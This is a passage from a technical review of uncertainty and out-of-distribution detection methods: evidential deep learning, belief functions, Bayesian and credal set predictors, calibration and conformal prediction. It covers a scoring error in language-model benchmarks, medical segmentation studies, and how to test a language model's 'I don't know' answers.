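On ARC-E, a detector that had appeared excellent was barely better than guessing. The CommonsenseQA rows are harder to interpret, because removing questions changed the test as well as the number of options. The original code had scored the mathematics questions correctly, and McNamara added the five-option figures only to show that the same mistake would have inflated those scores too.

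McNamara also proved that the problem comes from the mismatch in the number of options, not from having five of them. Adding an empty fifth option to every question, both familiar and OOD, changes the vacuities but not their order, so the AUROC stays the same. In an experiment with EDL on ARC-C, the AUROC was 0.581 whether both groups had four, five or eight options. When only the OOD questions got extra options, it rose to 0.851 with five options and 0.926 with eight.

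The mismatch especially inflated IB-EDL's scores. In McNamara's own implementation, it raised IB-EDL's AUROC on ARC-E from 0.545 to 0.972. This is probably because IB-EDL restrains the evidence, which keeps the vacuities of different questions close together. If nearly all of them lie within 25% of one another, multiplying one group's vacuities by 5/4 is enough to lift them above the other group's.

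The setting seems to have come from the code for Laplace-LoRA, a Bayesian method for adapting language models. From there it passed into the code for IB-EDL and for C-LoRA, a method published at a major conference in 2025, so the mistake affected work in both traditions. McNamara points out that each of these papers used the setting for all the methods it compared, so it need not have favoured one over another. However, it could have distorted the absolute scores and any comparison with other papers.

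Vacuity's corrected scores on ARC-E may not be a failure, because a model trained on science questions may be justifiably just as confident on another set of science questions. McNamara suggests treating the ARC collections as near-OOD at most. The mathematics questions are a clearer change of subject, and vacuity scored much higher on them, at 0.918 for EDL and 0.865 for the variant. The error had hidden this difference because all the collections looked easy to detect with five options.

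But even on mathematics, the evidence framework added little. Ranking the questions by the model's highest answer probability gave an AUROC of 0.912 for EDL and 0.914 for the variant. In McNamara's own implementation of the variant, this ranking reached 0.870, while ranking by vacuity reached only 0.723.

McNamara repeated the tests with a second language model, Qwen3.5-9B. After the correction, vacuity had an AUROC of 0.376 on ARC-E for EDL and 0.406 for the variant. Both are below 0.5, so the model tended to have more evidence for answers to the OOD questions than to the familiar ones, perhaps because ARC-E's questions are easy. On mathematics, the AUROC was 0.881 for EDL and 0.717 for the variant.

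Each corrected score comes from a single training run, so another run could give different values. McNamara's two implementations of the variant differed by 0.142 on mathematics. The drop caused by the correction is more reliable than the exact values, because in most tests it comes from scoring the same questions twice with the same trained model.

This mistake is less likely with an image classifier, because it uses the same fixed list of classes for every image. A classifier trained on cats, dogs and horses uses those three classes even when it computes vacuity for an image of a truck. But someone could still make the mistake by comparing its vacuity with that of a classifier trained on ten animals.

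### Driving and medicine

Manchingal used a random-set network to classify the weather for autonomous racing. This tests OOD detection only if the inputs include weather that was missing from the training data. If the network was trained on rain and sunshine, for example, high accuracy on those would not show that it can recognise snow as unfamiliar.

The medical studies have more detailed designs. *Deep evidential fusion with uncertainty quantification and reliability learning* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) compared belief functions with probabilistic methods on scans from 173 patients with lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. The networks had to mark the tumour regions using each patient's PET scan, which shows metabolic activity, and CT scan, which shows anatomy. Each of five rounds used 138 patients for training, 18 for testing and the rest for choosing the model.

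All the methods used a U-Net to compute features. The belief layer replaced the usual softmax with prototypes. The fusion network had separate belief layers for PET and CT, discounted their outputs and combined them by Dempster's rule.

| Method | Log loss | Calibration error | Overlap with the experts' outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary U-Net | 0.310 | 0.056 | 0.770 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.400 | 0.053 | 0.801 |
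| Deep ensemble of five | 0.343 | 0.063 | 0.802 |
| Belief layer | 0.191 | 0.050 | 0.805 |
| Fusion network | 0.180 | 0.045 | 0.811 |

Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, so confident mistakes raise it sharply. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The belief layer marked tumours about as accurately as dropout and the ensemble but had a much lower log loss, which suggests it was less often confidently wrong. The standard errors for the ordinary network, dropout and the ensemble were 0.07 to 0.09, so the advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

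This is better evidence for belief functions than most of the image benchmarks, because every method used the same type of feature network. But the test scans came from the same collection as the training scans, so the experiment doesn't show which method would detect a scan from an unfamiliar machine or a disease absent from the training set. It also tested probabilities derived from the belief functions, not the ignorance mass.

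The fusion network learned a reliability for each kind of scan. For background tissue, the reliability was 0.999 for PET and 0.863 for CT. For lymphoma, it was 0.996 and 0.975. The higher values for PET are consistent with single-scan results, in which a network with a belief layer had an overlap of 0.781 from PET and 0.543 from CT. However, the reliabilities are the same for every patient, so the network would still treat a badly distorted PET scan as almost fully reliable unless the distortion moved its features away from the prototypes.

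*Lymphoma segmentation from 3D PET-CT images using a deep evidential network* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study of the same disease, found a failure that ordinary accuracy tests would have missed. The study tried two ways of placing the prototypes before training. One placed them at random, and the other trained an ordinary U-Net, grouped its features into clusters and put a prototype at the centre of each.

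With random placement, the prototypes ended up among the features of background tissue. The network still separated tumour from background well, with an overlap of 0.833 compared with 0.846 for the second method, but the paper concludes that the network's ignorance mass "does not have a clear meaning". Ignorance mass in a prototype network measures distance from the prototypes, and these did not cover the training data, so the network could assign a high ignorance mass to a typical tumour. When the prototypes started from clusters, they covered both kinds of tissue, and a high ignorance mass did indicate unusual features.

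The 2023 fusion network also started from random prototypes, although it trained its feature networks first. Its good calibration therefore does not guarantee that its ignorance mass is meaningful.

Belief functions have also done well on hospital records. In *Towards accurate and reliable ICU outcome prediction*, Ruan, Tan and colleagues (2025) predicted deaths and long stays in intensive care from 41 recorded features, such as age and laboratory results, and clinical notes from the first 24 hours. They gave each source its own belief layer and combined the layers' outputs with Dempster's rule. The average squared error of the predicted probabilities was 26.8% lower for deaths and 15.1% lower for long stays than with the best existing method they tried.

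All the records came from one medical centre in the United States between 2001 and 2012, and the study excluded anyone under 18. Records from infants, or from patients with a disease that appeared after 2012, would properly test whether the model recognises an unfamiliar case.

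## How should a model report that an input is unfamiliar, and how can the report be checked?

A user can't tell from a single uncertainty score whether a photo is blurred, unfamiliar or contradicted by another sensor, and each problem needs a different response. The table gives suitable outputs for four inputs to the animal classifier. In the last row, a camera indicates a cat and a microphone indicates a dog. Each sensor is always right when it works, but has a 10% chance of being broken, in which case it outputs one of the three animals at random.

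| Input | Bayesian model | Belief-function model | What to tell the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred photo | 1/2 cat and 1/2 dog, with the sampled networks in agreement | 1/2 on {cat}, 1/2 on {dog}, almost nothing on Θ | "This is a cat or a dog. The photo is too blurred to tell which." |
| Thermal cat | A wide distribution over the class probabilities, including one for "something else" | Nearly all mass on Θ, with "something else" added to Θ | "This image is unlike the training photos. It may not show a cat, a dog or a horse." |
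| Truck | The same | The same | The same |
| Two sensors that disagree | 0.49 cat, 0.49 dog, 0.02 horse, and certainty that a sensor is broken | 0.09 on {cat}, 0.09 on {dog}, 0.01 on Θ, and a conflict mass of 0.81 | "The camera indicates a cat and the microphone a dog. At least one is broken." |

The thermal cat and the truck get the same report because a model trained only on ordinary photos has little basis for telling them apart. Both outputs include "something else" because the truck isn't on the original list.

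The message for these two rows contains no probabilities because a user who reads "cat: 25%" may think the system has some evidence about cats, when 25% is just the average that the wide distribution gives each of the four possible answers. Networks of both kinds can also be confident about trucks, so in practice the message has to depend on a separate unfamiliarity score with a tested threshold.

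Both models lead to the same bets in the sensor example. If we rescale the belief function's masses and share the part on Θ equally, we get 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. But a user who sees only those numbers might ask for a sharper photo when the problem is a broken sensor. The belief function provides a warning through the conflict mass, which is a by-product of combining the sensors' reports. The Bayesian model can give the same warning, but only if its developer includes a variable for whether each sensor works. The probability that at least one sensor is broken then rises from 19% to 100% when the sensors disagree.

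### The dispute over policy

Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* that models in general should start from ignorance, use data only to reduce it, and express what remains with credal sets, probability intervals or belief functions.

Their main complaint about Bayesian methods is the familiar one that a single distribution can't express ignorance. They add that priors can bias learning for a long time, that probability requires dividing evidence about a set among its members, and that Bayes' rule assumes definite evidence.

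Some of these objections are weaker than they sound. Bayes' rule handles the short-sighted witness well enough if we include the chance that the witness was drunk. Jeffreys designed his rule so that his priors would not change with the choice of variable, though Manchingal and colleagues claim that they do. They accept that priors over priors could solve part of the problem, and object mainly to the amount of computation required.

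The paper also reports that four "epistemic" models detected OOD inputs better than Bayesian networks and ensembles trained on CIFAR-10. But one of the four is an ensemble, and another builds its credal sets from the predictions of Bayesian networks or ensembles, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of representing ignorance differently.

Supporters of Bayesian deep learning make a more practical case. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), a doctoral thesis, credits Bayesian networks with better uncertainty estimates, better generalisation and more resistance to inputs designed to fool them. The claim about generalisation does not always hold, as Izmailov and colleagues found that a Bayesian average can be much less accurate than a single network on corrupted images. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) reports that people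 often see the Bayesian approach as a route to trustworthy AI, but warns that it requires a lot of computation.

*Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) supports Bayesian methods but acknowledges that nobody can interpret individual weights, which rules out informative priors over them, and that Bayesian inference doesn't scale as well as ordinary training. It leaves the networks as they are and borrows techniques from deep learning to reduce the computation Bayesian methods need.

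The two sides are closer than the title of the position paper suggests. Manchingal and colleagues want to generalise Bayesian methods, not abandon them. They also admit that most of their preferred methods offer no statistical guarantee of coverage, that nobody knows whether these methods will work for the largest models, and that the field has no accepted measure for comparing uncertain predictions. We can't predict from either side's general arguments what a particular network will output for a truck.

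### Several priors at once

One way to combine the two traditions is to train several Bayesian networks and keep their predictions separate. Caprio, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning*, do this in four steps:

1. Choose a few priors over the weights and, if desired, a few network architectures. Two to five of each is usually enough, according to the paper.
2. Compute an approximate posterior for every combination of prior and architecture.
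3. For a new input, compute one prediction from each posterior.
4. Report the credal set that contains these predictions and every weighted average of them.

The lowest entropy of any distribution in the set measures aleatoric uncertainty. The highest entropy minus the lowest measures epistemic uncertainty, which is zero if the set contains only one distribution.

The method can also report a set of answers. Suppose one network gives cat, dog and horse probabilities of 0.92, 0.06 and 0.02, and another gives 0.55, 0.42 and 0.03. The method reports {cat, dog}, the smallest set to which both networks give a total probability of at least 0.9. That guarantee depends on the networks' own probabilities, so if both misjudge a thermal image, the set can still omit the right answer.

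The credal set is wide only where the networks disagree, and nothing requires them to disagree about a truck. In the image tests, Caprio and colleagues used four networks with the same architecture and different random seeds for the prior. These are the average epistemic uncertainties for two of the training sets:

| Trained on | Familiar images | Three OOD collections |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.102 | 0.183 to 0.184 |
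| Handwritten digits | 0.188 | 0.162 to 0.190 |

For the digit networks, the average score hardly rose on unfamiliar images and fell on pictures of clothing. Yet the same score separated digits from the three OOD collections with AUROCs of 0.930 to 0.971. This is possible because AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, while a few digits with very high scores can raise the digits' average. So we can't read the score as an amount of ignorance. The digit networks' average *aleatoric* uncertainty roughly tripled on the OOD images, and Caprio and colleagues count this in the method's favour. But the increase seems to be a mislabelled warning, since it came from unfamiliar inputs and not from chance.

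The way they calculated epistemic uncertainty may be part of the problem. Finding the highest entropy in the whole set is hard, so they used a lower bound that compares only the original predictions. This bound can miss confident disagreement between networks, which should reveal an unfamiliar input. In the earlier example, two networks give the thermal image opposite labels, each with a probability of 0.95. Their entropies are equal, so the lower bound is zero, but the full set includes the even split, which makes the true value 0.71 bits.

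### Every plausible network

*Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (Löhr, Hofman and colleagues, 2025) avoids priors. It defines a model's *relative likelihood* as the probability the model gives to the training data divided by the highest probability any model gives them. The credal set contains the predictions of every model whose relative likelihood is at least a threshold α.

Suppose six of ten boxes from one source contain a cat. The best estimate of the chance of a cat is 0.6, and a chance of 0.5 has a relative likelihood of 0.82. If the report includes every chance with a relative likelihood of at least α, then α = 0.9 gives a range from about 0.53 to 0.67, which excludes 0.5, and α = 0.2 gives a range from 0.32 to 0.84. Lowering α makes the range more likely to include the true chance, but makes the report less informative.

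Nobody can list every plausible neural network, so the method trains a small ensemble and stops each member at a different relative likelihood between α and 1. To make the members differ, it initializes each one to assign almost all the probability to a different class, which for the animal classifier would be "cat", "dog" or "horse". Before training, the probability of each animal therefore ranges from nearly 0 to nearly 1 across the ensemble for every input, which closely approximates total ignorance.

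Training then narrows the range, and may do so for trucks as well. The initial certainty comes from a constant added to one class's score for every input. If training removes that constant to let the network classify animals, the constant is gone for trucks too. Disagreement about a truck remains only if training offset the constant through features that trucks lack.

The method's results on OOD detection show what the threshold does. These are AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-10:

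| Threshold α | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.948 | 0.916 |
| 0.8 | 0.906 | 0.884 |
| 0.4 | 0.739 | 0.796 |
| 0.2 | 0.582 | 0.700 |

Lowering α also widens the sets for familiar images, which makes familiar and unfamiliar inputs harder to tell apart, so the most cautious setting is the worst at detecting unfamiliar inputs. At α = 1, every member trains until it fits about as well as the best network, and the method performs much like a credal set built from an ordinary ensemble, which scored 0.957 and 0.916.

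Löhr and colleagues also tested their own version of credal Bayesian deep learning, which scored 0.907 on house numbers, compared with 0.851 in the original paper. The two studies used different networks, but Löhr and colleagues also searched for the highest entropy in the whole credal set instead of using the lower bound, which may explain some of the gain.

### How large is a credal set?

A report often needs one number for the amount of ignorance. Sale, Caprio and Hüllermeier (2023), in *Is the Volume of a Credal Set a Good Measure*, show that the volume of the credal set works for two classes, where it is the length of an interval, but not for more.

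With three classes, such as cat, dog and horse, every possible distribution is a point in a triangle, and complete ignorance is the whole triangle. Suppose we know only that the animal isn't a horse. The credal set then contains every split of probability between cat and dog, which is one edge of the triangle. An edge has no area, so measuring ignorance by area gives zero, even though the probability of a cat could be anything from 0 to 1. Sale and colleagues also prove that, with many classes, small changes to the boundary of a set can greatly change its volume.

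A model avoids this problem by reporting the lower and upper probability of each class. For the animal that isn't a horse, it would report 0 to 1 for "cat", 0 to 1 for "dog" and 0 for "horse".

### Checking a set against people's judgements

A credal set should contain the true class probabilities and be no wider than necessary. Löhr and colleagues measure both properties. *Coverage* is the share of inputs whose true distribution lies in the set, and *efficiency* is 1 minus the average gap between the upper and lower probabilities. A model that reports a probability range of 0 to 1 for every class has perfect coverage and an efficiency of 0, so neither measure is enough on its own.

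True probabilities are rarely available, so the researchers used datasets in which many people had labelled each item. If 60 of 100 people label a blurred photo "cat" and 40 label it "dog", the test uses 0.6 and 0.4 as the true probabilities. Changing α let their method reach a wide range of coverage values, but a rival ensemble method reached only low coverage on the language task because its members made such similar predictions.

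This is a sensible test for the blurred photo. It can also work for the thermal cat if people who can read thermal images label it, but not for the truck, because no way of dividing probability among cat, dog and horse is correct.

### Calibration of second-order predictions

A model is calibrated in the ordinary sense if, for example, events it gives a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a stricter version for models that output many probabilities for the same input, such as an ensemble. This version groups inputs that receive the same full set of predictions. A model is *epistemically calibrated* if, in every group, the variance of the predictions equals their average squared distance from the true frequency.

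Suppose two networks tell cats from dogs:

| Their probabilities of "cat" | Actual share of cats | Variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 50% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 50% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 70% | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The first two rows pass and the third fails by 0.04, the square of the 0.2 error in its average prediction. The average squared error always equals the variance plus the squared error of the average prediction, so the test in effect checks the average prediction within each group.

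It still catches mistakes that ordinary calibration misses. Suppose 30% of the photos rated 0.4 and 0.6 show cats, and 70% of an equal number rated 0.1 and 0.9 do. The average prediction is 0.5 in both groups, and half of all the photos show cats, so the model passes the ordinary test but fails the new one in both groups.

But the test doesn't check whether the networks disagree by the right amount. Any spread passes if the average is correct, as the first two rows show. Hoarau proves the related result that, in an epistemically calibrated model, the spread adds no information about the label once we know the average. Passing the test is therefore little evidence that the spread will reveal unfamiliar inputs.

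The experiments turned CIFAR-10 into ten yes-or-no tasks, such as "cat or not". Monte Carlo dropout and a similar method did well, while random forests, which average many decision trees, did worst. Bayesian logistic regression came second to last, although it had been almost perfectly calibrated on simulated data that suited its assumptions. So a result on one kind of data may not predict results on another, even without OOD inputs.

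### A guarantee, and where it ends

*Conformal prediction* uses a model's past errors to give a guarantee about its next prediction. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier, 2024) applies it to build credal sets. The method needs training data labelled with probabilities, which can come from many annotators, for example.

Suppose we set aside 99 photos that the classifier didn't train on. For each, we measure the distance between the predicted probabilities and the annotators' distribution. If the 90th smallest distance is 0.15, then for a new photo we report every distribution within 0.15 of the prediction.

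This set contains the true distribution with at least 90% probability, however bad the classifier is. If the new photo comes from the same source as the other 99, its distance is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the true distribution. The formal condition is *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the order of the photos wouldn't change the probability of seeing them.

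This argument fails for a thermal image because its rank is no longer equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100. If the classifier confidently mislabels thermal cats as dogs, nearly all their distances will be above 0.15, so their coverage will be close to zero. If such images make up 5% of the inputs and coverage on the rest stays at 90%, overall coverage falls to about 85.5%.

The reported set doesn't show that the input is unfamiliar either. In this version of the method, the distance limit is 0.15 for every input, so a thermal image classified as a dog with probability 0.98 gets a small set around "dog". Javanmardi and colleagues also describe a version based on Dirichlet distributions, whose sets can vary in size. But the thermal image would get a large set only if the network predicted a wide Dirichlet distribution for it, and nothing in the network's training ensures that.

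Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to the average over all inputs. If 5% of the calibration photos and 5% of the new ones are thermal, a method could fail on every thermal image and still reach 90% coverage overall by covering 94.7% of the others.

More common forms of conformal prediction report a set of classes instead of a set of distributions. Caprio and colleagues object that the size of such a set does not distinguish between the two kinds of uncertainty. A report of {cat, dog} could mean that the photo is blurred or that the model has seen too few photos like it.

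### What can still be checked

Without exchangeability, a developer can still test several narrower claims:

- The false alarm rate. Rank the unfamiliarity scores of ordinary photos and put the threshold at the level that only 5% exceed. The limit on false alarms concerns familiar inputs, so it holds whatever the OOD inputs look like. It says nothing about how many trucks the detector will miss.
- A change in the inputs as a whole. If 200 new photos should produce about 10 alarms and they produce 40, the source has almost certainly changed, even if nobody can say which photos are responsible.
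- Performance on a named kind of OOD input. With 99 labelled thermal images, the developer can repeat the conformal calculation and get a new guarantee for thermal images from the same source. If the classifier's typical error on them is 0.98, the new sets will contain almost every distribution, which is an honest report of ignorance.
- Accuracy after rejecting the most uncertain inputs. This works for altered images of known animals, because their labels stay valid.

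Caprio and colleagues ran the last kind of test on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, measuring average accuracy across a range of rejection rates. For the mildest corruption, their credal set method scored 0.982 and a single Bayesian network scored 0.754. For the most severe, the scores were 0.734 and 0.661. An ordinary average of several Bayesian networks did as well as the credal set method at both levels, so the gain came from using more networks.

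The developers also tested prediction regions for simulated racing cars. They trained the networks on cars that followed the centre, left or right of the track, then tested them on cars that took the fastest line, which curves more. The regions were meant to contain the car's next position 99% of the time. The credal method's regions did so 99.5% of the time, and the averaged networks' regions 98.0%. Over the whole predicted path, the credal method's coverage was only 94.3%. The developers could measure this shortfall because they had chosen the unfamiliar racing line and knew where the cars went.

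### When the model answers in words

A language model can report ignorance by writing "I don't know". Manchingal and colleagues suggest measuring it numerically. Their model would predict beliefs for sets of tokens, and the average width of its probability intervals would measure its uncertainty about a sentence. They hypothesize that this will produce more varied and accurate text, and they list the evaluation of such models as an open problem.

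One difficulty is that uncertainty about words differs from uncertainty about facts. A model may split its probability among "cat", "kitten" and "feline" with no uncertainty about the animal. It may also complete a false sentence with little uncertainty about any word.

The written statement needs its own test, because a model can output "I don't know" whatever its internal scores are. A developer could ask questions from familiar and unfamiliar subjects and record how often the model declines to answer and how often its answers are correct. If the model declined 60% of unfamiliar questions but also 55% of familiar ones, its refusals would be a poor guide to which questions were unfamiliar. McNamara's tests of vacuity don't provide this evidence, since they ranked questions by internal scores and didn't check whether the model would output "I don't know".
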